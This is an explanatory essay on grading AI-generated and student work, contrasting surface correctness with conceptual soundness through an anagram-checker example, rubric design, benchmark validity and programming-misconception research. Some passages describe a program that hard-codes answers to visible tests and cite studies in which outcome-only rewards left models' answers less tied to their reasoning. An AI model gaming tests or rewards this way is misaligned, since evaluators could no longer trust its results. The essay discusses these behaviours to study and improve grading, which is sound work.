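# Grading conceptual soundness versus surface correctness in AI-generated work

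## What is being graded, and why the right result can mislead

Teachers have long graded students' programs, proofs and essays. Companies and researchers now grade the same kinds of work from AI systems, partly to decide whether to use it and partly to compare systems. Graders tend to look first at what is easiest to see, such as whether a program prints the expected output, a final answer matches the key, or a proof is laid out like a proof. These visible features make up surface correctness. Conceptual soundness is a stronger property. It requires an approach that is valid for the whole problem, for reasons that hold beyond the cases somebody checked.

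An unsound method can give a correct answer even in school arithmetic. A pupil who reduces 16/64 by striking out both sixes correctly gets 1/4. The same trick wrongly turns 17/74 into 1/4, and trivial cases aside, it works for only three other proper fractions with two digits above and below the line. A method like this, which gives accepted results on the cases checked but does not solve the problem set, is a shortcut. A pupil who believes that fractions work by striking out shared digits has a misconception, a false belief about the concept. One who knows to divide top and bottom by 16 but miscopies the result as 1/5 has only made a slip. Programmers make slips too. *Discovering Multiple Design Approaches in Programming Assignment Submissions* (KN, Chakrabarti and Gupta, 2021) describes a beginner who forgets to increase a loop counter, so the program never stops. The paper attributes such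 errors more to nerves or unfamiliarity than to a lack of understanding, and notes that tests cannot distinguish the two causes.

### Four submissions to one problem

*Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka and colleagues, 2025), a study of automated marking, uses a small programming exercise that illustrates the difference. The exercise, taken from a practice website, is to decide whether two strings of lowercase letters are anagrams, meaning that they contain the same letters in any order. It comes with three sample tests: "geeks" and "kseeg" should give true, "allergy" and "allergic" false, and "g" and "g" true. Suppose a grader receives four programs and has only those three tests.

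Submission A, modelled on a student's program in that study, counts letters. It adds one to a letter's count for each appearance in the first string, subtracts one for each appearance in the second, and returns true if every count ends at zero. The method is right, but the student named the list of counts "charcount" and later typed "charCount". The language treats these as different names, so the program does not compile.

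Submission B adds up the numerical codes computers use for the characters in each string (97 for a, 98 for b and so on) and compares the two totals. It passes all three tests but wrongly accepts "ad" and "bc", since 97 + 100 and 98 + 99 both make 197. Submission C sorts the letters of each string and compares the results. Two strings are anagrams exactly when their sorted forms are identical, so C is right on every input. Submission D stores the answers to the three sample pairs and returns them without comparing any letters.

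| Submission | Method | Sample tests passed | Rank by tests | Rank by soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Counts letters; misspelled variable, does not compile | 0 of 3 | 4 | 2 |
| B | Compares sums of character codes | 3 of 3 | 1 (tied) | 3 (tied) |
| C | Sorts both strings and compares them | 3 of 3 | 1 (tied) | 1 |
| D | Returns stored answers to the sample tests | 3 of 3 | 1 (tied) | 3 (tied) |

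A should rank above B and D because changing one letter fixes it, while B and D each need a new method. Neither B nor D solves the problem, but B should arguably rank above D because anagrams always have equal sums, so B never rejects a genuine pair.

Running more random tests and grading by the share passed would still rank B above A. Of the 456,976 ordered pairs of two-letter strings, B answers 97.7% correctly, while A scores zero. A program that always returned false would score higher than either, at 99.7%, because so few random pairs are anagrams.

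An autograder marks submissions by running them against tests. According to the review *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education* (2023), tests let instructors mark large numbers of assignments quickly and give students almost immediate feedback. The review also notes a drawback, that instructors come to set small, closed assignments because those suit the tool.

A rubric is a written list of criteria with levels or marks for each. Pathak and colleagues wrote one for the anagram problem that gives, for instance, one mark for starting every letter count at zero, and has a separate path for solutions that sort. Human graders using it gave the program behind A full marks. A model grader is a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, instructed to mark work. Pathak and colleagues told one of their model graders to ignore syntax errors and judge the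 logic, and used a compiler to check the syntax.

Any of these instruments should be both reliable and valid. Reliability is the extent to which independent graders, or repeated runs of the same grader, give the same work the same mark. Validity is whether the mark measures what the grader wants to measure. The three sample tests are perfectly reliable, since B will score three out of three every time. But agreement between runs does not make the tests more valid, and they have very little validity as a measure of soundness.

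The same weakness affects benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% scored answers at least partly by exact match with a key, and 40.7% used only exact matching. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured the ability it was named for. Exact matching is often a sensible choice, but it directly shows only whether the final answer is right. GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, so interpreting its scores that way requires a separate argument that correct answers reflect sound reasoning.

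### Grading the work and grading the worker

So far the question has been whether a piece of work is sound. Teachers, though, mostly want to know whether the person who made it understands. They use the program as evidence and may well throw it away after marking it.

KN and colleagues give an example in which the two questions get different answers. An assignment asks for a list sorted by quicksort, and a student submits merge sort, a different sorting method. The output is identical and would satisfy a customer who wanted a sorted list, but KN and colleagues count the submission as incorrect because the assignment was to implement quicksort. Teachers often set problems whose solutions nobody needs, and soundness always depends on the problem as set.

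A case from mathematics teaching shows clearly how right answers can mislead about the person who produced them. Erlwanger (1973), in *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, interviewed a twelve-year-old whose teacher regarded him as one of her best pupils. Benny's class worked alone through a graded programme, an aide checked the answers against a key, and 80% was enough to move on. Benny explained that he turned fractions into decimals by adding the numerator and denominator and then placing the point, so 2/10 became 1.2, and both 4/11 and 11/4 became 1.5. He multiplied decimals correctly, treating the digits as whole numbers and counting the decimal places, and got .024 for .2 × .3 × .4. A page of multiplication exercises would therefore not have revealed that he added decimals the same way, getting .07 for .3 + .4.

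The key also listed only one form of each answer, so by Benny's account an equal fraction in another form counted as a mistake. When he scored below 80%, he looked for the pattern in the keyed answers and changed his own to fit. His case shows that a pupil can meet every formal standard of mastery, year after year, with private rules that make no sense, and that a grader who sees only answers has no way of finding out. A single case cannot show how common this was.

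A little probability explains when the inference from work to worker is safe. Many tutoring programs treat mastery of a skill as a hidden yes-or-no fact and revise its probability after each answer. Let *p* be the probability of mastery beforehand, *s* the chance that a pupil who has mastered the skill slips, and *g* the chance that a pupil who has not gets the answer right anyway. After a right answer the probability of mastery is

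*p*(1 − *s*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*).

With *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.1, if *g*, the chance of being right without understanding, is 0.2, a right answer raises the probability of understanding from 0.5 to 0.82. If *g* is 0.8, the same answer raises it only to 0.53, so the grader learns little from marking it.

AI has made it much easier to complete programming exercises correctly without understanding them. In *AI Has Not Made Computer Science Assessment Obsolete*, Rane (2026), a school teacher, describes students who handed in correct programs unusually fast and then had little to say about why the algorithm worked. Rane argues that working code used to be fair evidence of understanding because students could not easily produce it otherwise. In the terms of the formula, AI has raised *g*. Rane now has students explain, test and adapt what they submit.

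Evaluators of AI output often care only about the product, as a customer would. A firm that asks a language model for an anagram checker needs to know whether the checker works, not whether the model understands anagrams. The model's understanding matters when someone wants to predict how it will do on the next task, as most benchmarks try to. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capability as what social scientists call a construct, a quantity that researchers can't measure directly and have to infer from several imperfect measurements.

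Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask what justifies that inference. An exam can include only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but they argue that it works for people because people misunderstand concepts in few and regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question reveals the mistake. They call a minimal set of questions a keystone if any person who answers all of them correctly must understand the concept. The same set isn't guaranteed to work for a language model. The guarantee carries over if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do, which has to be tested empirically.

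The Potemkin paper's evidence suggested that models misunderstand concepts in different ways than people do. Seven models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but after a correct definition they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. Newer models have since replaced those seven, so the percentages are out of date. The argument still holds, but it proves less than the word "Potemkin" suggests. It shows that an exam designed for people can certify a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do, and it leaves open whether any model in use today meets that condition.

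### Why the gap matters more for AI output

Polished writing used to take effort, so graders could treat it as a sign of quality. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among preprints without signs of AI assistance, but a lower chance among AI-assisted ones. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. The study inferred AI use imperfectly from abstracts and cannot show that AI caused the change, and its data end in June 2024. Models have become better writers since then, so there is little reason to expect complex prose to become a sign of quality again.

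Explanations have the same problem. *From Small to Large* (2026) prints two models' answers to one medical examination question side by side. The answers are alike in length, form and confidence, but they differ on a single anatomical fact, which makes one of them wrong. This is one chosen example, but *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found the pattern across 38 models and 60 tasks in graduate economics. Adding a misleading passage to the question lowered the share of correct answers from 0.622 to 0.491, but the explanations stayed as coherent as before, so a grader who judged them by form would have missed the drop.

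A model can also reach a right answer through bad reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 written chains of reasoning from three small open models and judged the reasoning flawed behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model. These percentages depend on the study's threshold for "flawed", and a wordier model has more chances to fall below it. Applying them to the largest current systems would be a mistake.

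Developers also use grades to train models, which strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If the three anagram tests were the reward, B, C and D would receive the same reward and A would receive none. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Accuracy improved, but in 19 of the 40 tasks in their main experiment, the answer came to depend less on the written reasoning.

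### When the right result is enough

Soundness is not always worth the extra effort. If someone will check every output that gets used, the method's behaviour on other inputs does not matter. For example, Submission B would serve a crossword solver who wants to find the anagrams of one word in a long list. It never rejects a true anagram, so its only mistakes are false anagrams in the shortlist, where the solver can see them, and the solver can discard the program afterwards. Surface correctness also suffices when the tests cover every possible input. A function that gives the number of days in each month of a non-leap year has only twelve possible inputs, so D's method, a table of stored answers, is sound for that problem.

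Both exceptions are narrower than they look. Checking outputs one by one works only if the checker can recognise a wrong one, which is easy for anagrams but hard for anatomy. Throwaway programs also tend to stay in use, and B becomes a liability once someone builds it into a service whose results nobody reads.

Banking supervisors have had to make this a working rule for the statistical models that banks use to estimate risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, revised in April 2026, treats conceptual soundness and "outcomes analysis", the comparison of a model's output with what then happened, as separate parts of validation. It calls for more rigorous checking when a model is more complex or more depends on it, and advises further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose. The guidance excludes generative AI because it is too new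 and changes too quickly. The crossword solver's program raises the same issue on a small scale, since B was acceptable because of how it was used and who checked it, and both can change when the code is reused.

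## How students' misconceptions survive in working programs

A student who hands in Submission B, the anagram checker that adds up character codes, may believe that words with equal sums must contain the same letters. Another student may know that "ad" and "bc" are a counterexample and hope that nobody tests them. Their programs are identical, but a teacher would want to know which student holds the false belief, because it will turn up again in later work. Researchers in computing education have studied such beliefs since at least the early 1980s, and some of the beliefs they found never affect a program's output.

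### What counts as a misconception

*When Test Cases Are Not Enough* (Silva, Caceffo and Azevedo, 2023) draws on a 2017 literature review by Qian and Lehman that sorts beginners' difficulties into three levels. Syntactic knowledge covers a language's written rules, such as where Java needs a semicolon. Conceptual knowledge covers what constructs like variables and loops do, and strategic knowledge is the ability to apply the other two to solve a problem. Qian and Lehman place misconceptions at the conceptual level, so a student who doesn't know where semicolons go has a difficulty but not, in their sense, a misconception.

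A teacher needs an account of what a loop does to say that a student is wrong about it. Du Boulay and colleagues called this account the notional machine, an idealised computer whose behaviour follows from the programming language. Fincher, Jeuring and colleagues (2020), in *Notional Machines in Computing Education*, trace the term to Edinburgh in the 1970s, where du Boulay's group taught the language Logo to children and trainee teachers. In their manual, the group drew commands as workers who heard inputs and spoke results. The student's own picture of the computer, called a mental model, is usually incomplete and may not match the notional machine.

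A mismatch can be invisible from outside. This Python program prints 0, 1 and 2:

```python
for k in range(3):
    print(k)
    k = k + 1
```

The last line has no effect on what the program prints, because Python gives k its next value at the start of each iteration, even if the program has changed k. A student who writes that line may believe that the counter only changes when the program changes it. Testing the output cannot reveal this belief. In Java, the usual counting loop continues from the changed value, so the equivalent program would print only 0 and 2, and the student would discover the mistake.

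Because languages differ like this, *A Curated Inventory of Programming Language Misconceptions* (Chiodini, Moreno Santos and colleagues, 2021) ties each misconception to a particular language. It counts a statement as a misconception only if the language's own rules alone can disprove it. "Every `if` in Python needs an `else`" would qualify, but "JavaScript is better than Java" does not. The inventory also separates beliefs from symptoms. A program that is off by one position in a list may come from a student who thinks positions start at 1, but the error alone doesn't establish that.

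Two of the researchers independently applied the definition to all 486 entries in three collections and agreed on 81% of the classifications. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.66. After discussion, they accepted 114 of the 162 entries in a well-known catalogue by Juha Sorva and found that 23 of the 198 entries in their own inventory did not meet the definition.

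The definition is precise partly because it leaves out strategic knowledge, but graders need to consider strategy when they judge whether an approach is sound. Submission B breaks no rule of its language, and its author may understand loops and characters well. The false belief is about sums, so a catalogue of language misconceptions would not include it. Albrecht and Grabowski (2019), in *Sometimes It's Just Sloppiness*, inspected 12,371 submissions by 280 students in a C programming course and found that sloppiness caused a large share of the errors. Apart from sloppiness, students had the most trouble with strategy.

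### How a concept inventory exposes a belief

A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test in which each wrong option matches a known misunderstanding. Physics teachers built the best-known one, the Force Concept Inventory. According to *Building a Concept Inventory for Numerical Methods*, its developers first asked open questions, then used the common wrong answers as options. In computing, Kaczmarczyk, Petrick and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying Student Misconceptions of Programming*, added formal interviews, which revealed false beliefs about how a computer stores data in memory. Developers then test the questions on students and check the results statistically. *A Validated Concept Inventory for Basic Data Structures* lists evidence of validity and easy grading without training among the requirements. Researchers have since applied the method to more advanced topics, as in *Construction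 and Preliminary Validation of a Dynamic Programming Concept Inventory* (2024).

Experienced teachers' memories may be an unreliable source for the wrong options, though using them would be quicker. A study described in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Novice Programming Mistakes* (2016) found that teachers agreed only weakly about which Java mistakes are most common. Their rankings matched data from over 100,000 students only moderately, and more experienced teachers did no better. Lu and Krishnamurthi (2024), in *Identifying and Correcting Programming Language Behavior Misconceptions*, attribute part of the difficulty to experts' blind spots, and drew their own list from several years of student work.

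A multiple-choice question in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin, 2026) shows how a well-chosen wrong option can point to a particular belief. The program creates an empty list, then checks whether the list has any items and whether the first item is 1. It prints one message if both are true and "safe" otherwise. Because the list is empty, Python stops at the first check and prints "safe". A student who believes that Python always evaluates both sides of an "and" will expect it to look for a first item that doesn't exist, and will choose the option that predicts an error. A student could still get the right answer by a lucky guess.

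### False beliefs in accepted homework

Homework gives the grader much less control, because students choose their own constructs and can avoid the ones they don't understand. Silva and colleagues nevertheless looked for misconceptions in homework that had passed every test. The homework came from the introductory Python course at the University of Campinas in Brazil, which about 600 students take each term. An autograder bases their marks on the number of tests passed. On six assignments from the first half of a 2020 term, 2,874 of 2,959 final submissions passed every test. The researchers read 2,441 of those programs and found 45 recurring patterns that suggested a misunderstanding.

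They then asked instructors which patterns were severe, meaning that they urgently needed explaining in class. Of the 32 who answered, 18 worked in Brazil and nine in the United States. Each pattern's score was the number of instructors who agreed that it was severe minus the number who disagreed, were neutral or left the question blank. Fifteen patterns scored above 10. The altered loop counter scored highest, with 31 instructors agreeing, and an unused import scored lowest, with five.

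To see how common the severe patterns were, the researchers wrote software that detects 14 of the 15 and ran it on 11,141 accepted programs from two terms. One researcher also talked to 20 students, who gave reasons for ten of the patterns. The table shows a selection.

| Pattern in accepted code | Instructors calling it severe (of 32) | Share of accepted programs | Reasons students gave |
|---|---|---|---|
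| Changes a `for` loop's counter inside the loop | 31 | 1.8% | Thought it needed updating by hand; inattention |
| Tests a `while` condition again inside the loop | 26 | 0.9% | Thought the test was required; wanted to be safe |
| Uses uninformative names | 24 | 36.7% | Speed; copied letters from the assignment |
| Function reads variables it was not given | 24 | 6.4% | Saw that the program worked anyway |
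| Contains a statement with no effect | 24 | 0.3% | Thought `else` was mandatory and needed filling |
| Retests a condition already settled | 23 | 2.4% | Did not understand `elif`; wanted to be safe |
| Reuses the name of a built-in function | 22 | 1.9% | Did not notice |
| Stores answers to the visible tests | 22 | Not measured | None recorded |

The most common pattern, uninformative variable names, is among the least convincing as evidence of a misconception. A student who names a variable `x` to save time has no false belief about Python, and the software checked little more than the length of each name. Some students attributed other patterns to a false belief about loops or `elif`, but each of those patterns appeared in fewer than 3% of programs. Even among students who retested a `while` condition, some thought Python required it and others wanted to be sure of passing.

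Submission D, which returns stored answers, belongs in the table's last row. The researchers couldn't write a general detector for this pattern because recognising it depends on knowing the tests. Instructors thought students who did this either misunderstood the autograder or were trying to cheat it.

### Is an unnecessary `else` a misconception?

Silva and colleagues introduce the idea with a small program that checks whether a number is negative. The version below is slightly adapted, and its last line contains a filler that some of their students used.

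```python
n = int(input())
if n >= 0:
    print("zero or positive")
elif n < 0:
    print("negative")
else:
    True
```

The last branch can never run, because every whole number is either at least zero or below zero. Silva and colleagues think the student probably believed that `else` was mandatory. That would be a misconception even under Chiodini and colleagues' strict definition, since Python's grammar allows an `if` without an `else`.

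But the same program could come from a student who doesn't realise that Python reaches the `elif` only when the first condition has failed, or from one who understands both points and likes to spell out every case. One instructor in the study suggested that retesting conditions might help students organise their thoughts. Experienced programmers sometimes add a final branch deliberately, to catch a case they haven't thought of. This program would have such a case if it read decimals, because Python accepts "nan" (not a number) as a decimal, and nan is neither at least zero nor below zero.

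The instructors rated the retested condition as more serious than the spare branch, with a score of 14 against 6, and only the retested condition made the list of severe patterns. The conversations confirm that some students think `else` is mandatory, but this program is only weak evidence that this student does. On its own, it shows clumsy style and gives the teacher a reason to ask the student about it. The filler strengthens the evidence slightly, because a programmer who wanted a safety net would more likely have put an error message there. The student's other programs would be much more informative, since a single `if` without an `else` in any of them would be strong evidence that the student doesn't hold the belief.

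### Telling a slip from a false belief

The cause can be just as unclear when the program fails. *McMining* (Al-Hossami and Bunescu, 2025) describes a student who tries to compute the factorial of n, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, by multiplying the values of `range(n)`. In Python those values start at 0, so the answer is 0 for every positive n. The student may believe that the values run from 1 to n, or may have typed i by mistake instead of i + 1.

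More programs can help the teacher tell a false belief from a slip. Suppose, for illustration, that one student in five holds the false belief. Those students make the error in 90% of the programs that call for such a loop, and everyone else makes it by accident in 10%. One faulty program raises the probability of a false belief from 0.20 to 0.69, so a slip is still quite possible. Three faulty programs in a row raise it above 0.99. If the first program is faulty but the second is correct, the probability returns to 0.20. This assumes that the programs are independent evidence, so a loop that the student copied from one assignment to the next should count only once.

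Al-Hossami and Bunescu tested whether language models can find such patterns. They listed 67 misconceptions, 64 documented and three invented, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite correct programs as a student with a given misconception might. This produced 339 sets of four to eight programs. In 279 sets, some programs contained a planted misconception, and the other 60 sets contained only correct code. The tested models had to describe the misconception in words or answer that there was none.

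In single-sample mining, the model reads one program at a time, and the misconception it names most often is chosen. In multi-sample mining, it reads the whole set together and looks for the misconception that most of the programs share. The published version of *McMining* (Al-Hossami and Bunescu, 2026) reports a best accuracy of 81.4%, revised from 82.0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading whole sets with its reasoning mode on. The best single-sample result was 77.7%, from OpenAI's o3-mini. The advantage depended on the model, though, and single-sample mining was more accurate in three of the six set-ups. Both methods use every program in the set, so the comparison tests how to combine the evidence and doesn't measure how much a second program adds to the first.

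A more serious weakness is false alarms. The best system was right on 93.3% of the sets with a planted misconception but on only 59.3% of the sets with correct code, so it wrongly reported a misconception in about four in ten of the correct sets. False alarms look less harmful on the benchmark than they are, because 82% of its sets contained a misconception. If only one student in ten in a class had a misconception, about four in five of the system's reports would be wrong at the same rates.

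Al-Hossami and Bunescu reply that a teacher could first run the tests and set aside the students whose programs all pass. That would remove most of the false alarms, but it would also exclude the student with the useless line in the `for` loop and everyone else whose false belief hasn't yet caused a test to fail. Their proposal makes sense for finding the causes of bugs, but it misses the misconceptions in working code, which the tests can't detect.

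It is also unclear how well the system would work on real students' programs, which Al-Hossami and Bunescu leave to future work. A model wrote the faulty code, and real students may hold several misconceptions at once. The system also described 41 misconceptions that nobody had planted, and another model confirmed that the code fitted the descriptions. Since no student wrote that code, these are at best beliefs that a student could have. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well raise fewer false alarms.

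Yeltekin's tests from October 2026 do use newer models. Given a question and the wrong answer that a misconception would produce, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI described the misconception correctly 85% to 92% of the time, and 92% to 98% of the time when they could choose from a list of 30. But the tests again involved no real students, and every wrong answer came from a known misconception rather than a slip, so they couldn't measure how often the models mistake slips for misconceptions.

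### Which of these errors appear in AI-written code

Current models seem to show few of the misconceptions in the language catalogues. Yeltekin had a model write two questions for each of 30 Python misconceptions from Chiodini and colleagues' inventory, then reviewed the questions by hand. All six Anthropic and OpenAI models answered all 60 correctly. Two small open models, both 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, answered 50 correctly each. The questions test whether a model can predict what short programs do, but not whether it chooses a sound method for a longer task, which is where Albrecht and Grabowski's students struggled most.

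The untidy patterns in the list of 45 have closer parallels in AI-written code. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared 787,562 functions by human programmers with AI versions written from the same short descriptions. The AI functions were about half as long, with about half the branching, and their defects tended to be simple and repetitive, such as unused inputs. Silva and colleagues list a similar fault, the unused variable, which their instructors did not consider severe. It probably means carelessness when a student does it, but an unused input in AI-written code deserves a closer look because the function may be ignoring part of the request.

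The human programmers in that comparison were open-source developers, so it doesn't directly show how AI code differs from students' code. Its main AI systems are also no longer current. Improta and colleagues ran a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks from a benchmark of functions especially prone to problems, and their analysis tools still reported defects in about two thirds of the programs. These tools inspect code without running it, and many of their warnings concern style, so a reported defect doesn't necessarily mean that the program gave a wrong answer.

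Other errors have no obvious place in the student catalogues. The best-known is the hallucinated function or library, which the model uses as if it existed. Students misremember names too, but Improta and colleagues count hallucinations among the errors that reviewers used to human code have not learned to expect. In Python, a call to a missing function may cause no error until the program reaches that line, so the program can pass any test that doesn't run it. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites earlier work comparing model and human errors. Fan and colleagues found that Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, made many common human mistakes but also added irrelevant helper functions. Tambon and colleagues described ten bug patterns that differ from those in human code.

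Nobody can yet say reliably what share of the bugs each kind makes up. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that the categories overlap, since a hallucination can also be a missing feature, and that differences between studies make their counts hard to compare. The categories also describe only symptoms. Education researchers interviewed students to connect symptoms with beliefs, but we can't assume that those connections hold for models, as with the human exams that Mancoridis and colleagues discuss.

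Graders can give a model the same task many times, which is an advantage they lack with students. An error in nine runs out of ten is probably not a random slip, but it may not come from a false belief about the language either. All ten runs share the same instructions, much as a student's assignments may share a copied loop, and those instructions may be causing the error. When Yeltekin told the models to answer as if they held a given misconception, Anthropic's Opus 5 chose the matching wrong answer 96.7% of the time, although it had answered every question correctly without that instruction. To find out whether the wording of a task is causing an error, a grader has to change the wording and run the task again.

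## Turning a judgement of approach into marks

After working out what is wrong with a piece of work, a grader still has to decide how many marks to deduct. Submission A, the letter counter with a misspelled variable, and Submission B, which compares sums of character codes, each contain one mistake. A marking scheme that deducted the same amount for every mistake would penalise A's typing error as heavily as B's wrong method.

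Rubrics come in two main forms. A holistic rubric describes several levels of work, and the grader picks the level that fits best. An analytic rubric lists separate criteria, which the grader marks one by one and then combines. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for model graders, favours the analytic kind, partly because a model asked for a single overall score may give much of the work the same one, such as 3 out of 5. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) includes separable criteria in its definition of a rubric.

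Rubrics also differ in how closely they fit the question. A general rubric covers whether code is correct, efficient and readable, and a teacher can reuse it for any assignment. A question-specific rubric lists the steps that solve one problem. It gives the grader more specific guidance, but somebody has to write a new one for each question and think of the different ways to answer it.

### Marks for method and marks for results

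Examiners in school mathematics mark the method and the answer separately. AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/2H Higher Tier Paper 2 Calculator Mark scheme* (2024), for an exam that pupils in England take at about 16, has M marks for a correct method, A marks for accuracy that follows from a correct method, and B marks that don't depend on the method. In one three-mark question, pupils have to find the number that becomes 2.2 million after a 12% cut. The sound method is to divide 2.2 million by 0.88, which gives 2.5 million. A pupil who adds 12% to 2.2 million instead gets 2.464 million, which rounds to the same 2.5 million. AQA awards that pupil one mark, for converting a number to standard form (2.5 × 10⁶), and nothing for the percentage.

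Pupils lose far fewer marks for slips. A pupil who miscopies a number from the question loses at most two accuracy marks and can still earn the method marks. Pupils can also earn "follow-through" marks for correct working after an earlier mistake. Pearson (2024), another exam board, tells teachers that A-level candidates can earn accuracy marks only if they have earned the relevant method marks. Ordinary exams therefore already withhold marks for a right answer when the method is wrong.

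This only works when the examiner can see the method. AQA gives pupils the benefit of the doubt when it's unclear whether an answer came from a wrong method, and a correct answer generally earns full marks if the question didn't ask for working. The line between method and accuracy is also partly a convention. In Pearson's mechanics papers, leaving out *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, when resolving forces counts as an accuracy error, but leaving out the mass counts as a method error.

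Some rubrics quantify the difference. *Interpretability Framework for LLMs in Undergraduate Calculus* (2025) marks students and language models on the same scale. A correct method with a minor slip usually earns 80–90% of the marks, while a wrong method with some relevant steps earns at most 25–30%. A would therefore score well and B badly, as they should.

*Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes rubrics automatically, takes the opposite approach. It instructs the model to make criteria "outcome-grounded, not method-grounded", so that they reward whatever affects whether the answer is right, rather than a particular derivation. The rule protects Submission C, which sorts the letters, from a grader who expected letter counting. But if graders check only the three sample tests, the rule also protects D, which stores the answers. Pearson's guidance avoids both problems by usually giving full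 credit to any valid method that leads to a correct solution, unless the question demands a specific one. The examiner then has to judge whether an unfamiliar method is valid, which takes more expertise than comparing it with a list.

### Adding marks up and gating them

Once the grader has judged each criterion, something has to combine the judgements. The usual way is to add them. In the notation of *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a rubric has *K* criteria, and *v*ₖ is 1 if the work meets criterion *k* and 0 if it does not. Each criterion has a weight *w*ₖ of zero or more, and the weights sum to 1. The additive score is

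*s* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*v*ₖ.

Every criterion here counts independently, so enough small successes can make up for a failure on the main criterion. Giving the main criterion more weight reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the work can still earn marks on the others.

Gated scoring adds a rule by which some marks count only if the work meets a foundational criterion. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, use two such rules in a benchmark of 100 programming tasks written by working engineers. A gate is a condition that the engineers would not trade against anything else, such as leaving a project's existing tests untouched. A blocker is an essential property of the solution. If *s* is the additive score and *c* is a cap below 1, such as 0.60, the final score is

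- 0 if any gate fails;
- the smaller of *s* and *c* if the gates pass but a blocker fails;
- *s* otherwise.

Failing a blocker caps a program's score at 0.60. This lowers an additive score of 0.90 to 0.60 but leaves a score of 0.40 unchanged, so the cap affects only programs that score well on the other criteria.

Vrdoljak and colleagues keep partial credit because they would have learned little about the weaker models from pass-or-fail grading. Four of the seven models they tested earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of runs. With partial credit, the same four scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and one was clearly ahead of the other three.

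Some designers rule out gating by requiring independent criteria. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, specifies that the score on one rubric item must not depend on any other. A grader who has just failed a program on one point may be harsher on the next, which is a good reason to judge each criterion separately. But a short program can still apply the gates afterwards, when it adds up the marks.

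Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, tested a system of this kind. The system turns a rubric into a fixed procedure, which can include caps and vetoes, before the model grader sees any answer. On four sets of answers with reference scores from 1 to 5, the procedure gave the exact reference score more often than a weighted sum of the same criterion judgements did, by 0.36 to 5.79 percentage points. On two of the sets, however, the weighted sum came within one point of the reference more often. The procedure also had other rules for combining and rounding scores, so the experiment is only weak evidence for gating itself.

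### The anagram programs under four schemes

Pathak and colleagues' rubric for the anagram problem lists three solution paths, each worth four marks. The first is A's method, with one mark for each step:

1. Start a count at zero for every letter.
2. Add one to the matching count for each letter of the first word.
3. Subtract one for each letter of the second word.
4. Return true only if every count is zero.

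The second path counts the letters of each word separately and compares the counts. The third gives two marks for sorting both words and two for comparing the results, as C does.

The table shows the marks for the four submissions when graded by the sample tests, by the first path alone, by all three paths and by a gated rubric. A submission passes the gate if its method, typed correctly, would be right for every pair of words. It can then earn four marks for the steps of its method and a fifth for running and passing the tests. A submission that fails the gate gets zero. Where the table shows a range, a grader who reads the rubric literally gives the lower mark, and one who also credits steps similar to those in the rubric gives the higher.

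| Submission | Tests (of 3) | Letter-counting path (of 4) | Three paths (of 4) | Gated (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: counts letters, misspelled variable | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B: compares sums of codes | 3 | 0–3 | 0–3 | 0 |
| C: sorts and compares | 3 | 0–1 | 4 | 5 |
| D: returns stored answers | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The letter-counting rubric gives A the credit it deserves but penalises C for solving the problem another way. C never counts anything, so a literal grader gives it zero, the same as D. A generous grader could do worse by scoring B, which is unsound, above C, which is sound. B goes through each word adding something up and checks whether the results agree, so it could get three marks for resembling the rubric's method, while C would get one for the final comparison.

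With all three paths available, C gets full marks, but B can still get some credit because it looks like the second path. No list of paths is complete, either. A student could give every letter its own prime number, multiply the primes for each word and compare the products. Since a number has only one prime factorisation, the products are equal exactly when the words are anagrams, provided the language can store very large numbers. "ad" and "bc", the pair B gets wrong, become 2 × 7 = 14 and 3 × 5 = 15. This method is sound but follows none of the three paths, and a hurried grader might well mistake it for B.

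The gated rubric ranks the submissions correctly only if the grader notices that B is wrong. A grader who never thinks of a pair like "ad" and "bc" will let B through the gate. B then gets three marks for resemblance and one for passing the tests, the same total as A. The gate also ignores the difference between B and D, even though B at least never rejects a true anagram.

A gate also does more harm than an additive rubric when a grader wrongly fails sound work. Suppose this happens one time in 20 on each criterion, independently of the others. Under an additive rubric with four equal criteria, a sound program loses at least one mark 19% of the time, but loses all four only about six times in a million. With a gate in front, the program scores zero in one case out of 20. A gate therefore makes sense only for a criterion that graders can judge reliably, or that someone will check twice.

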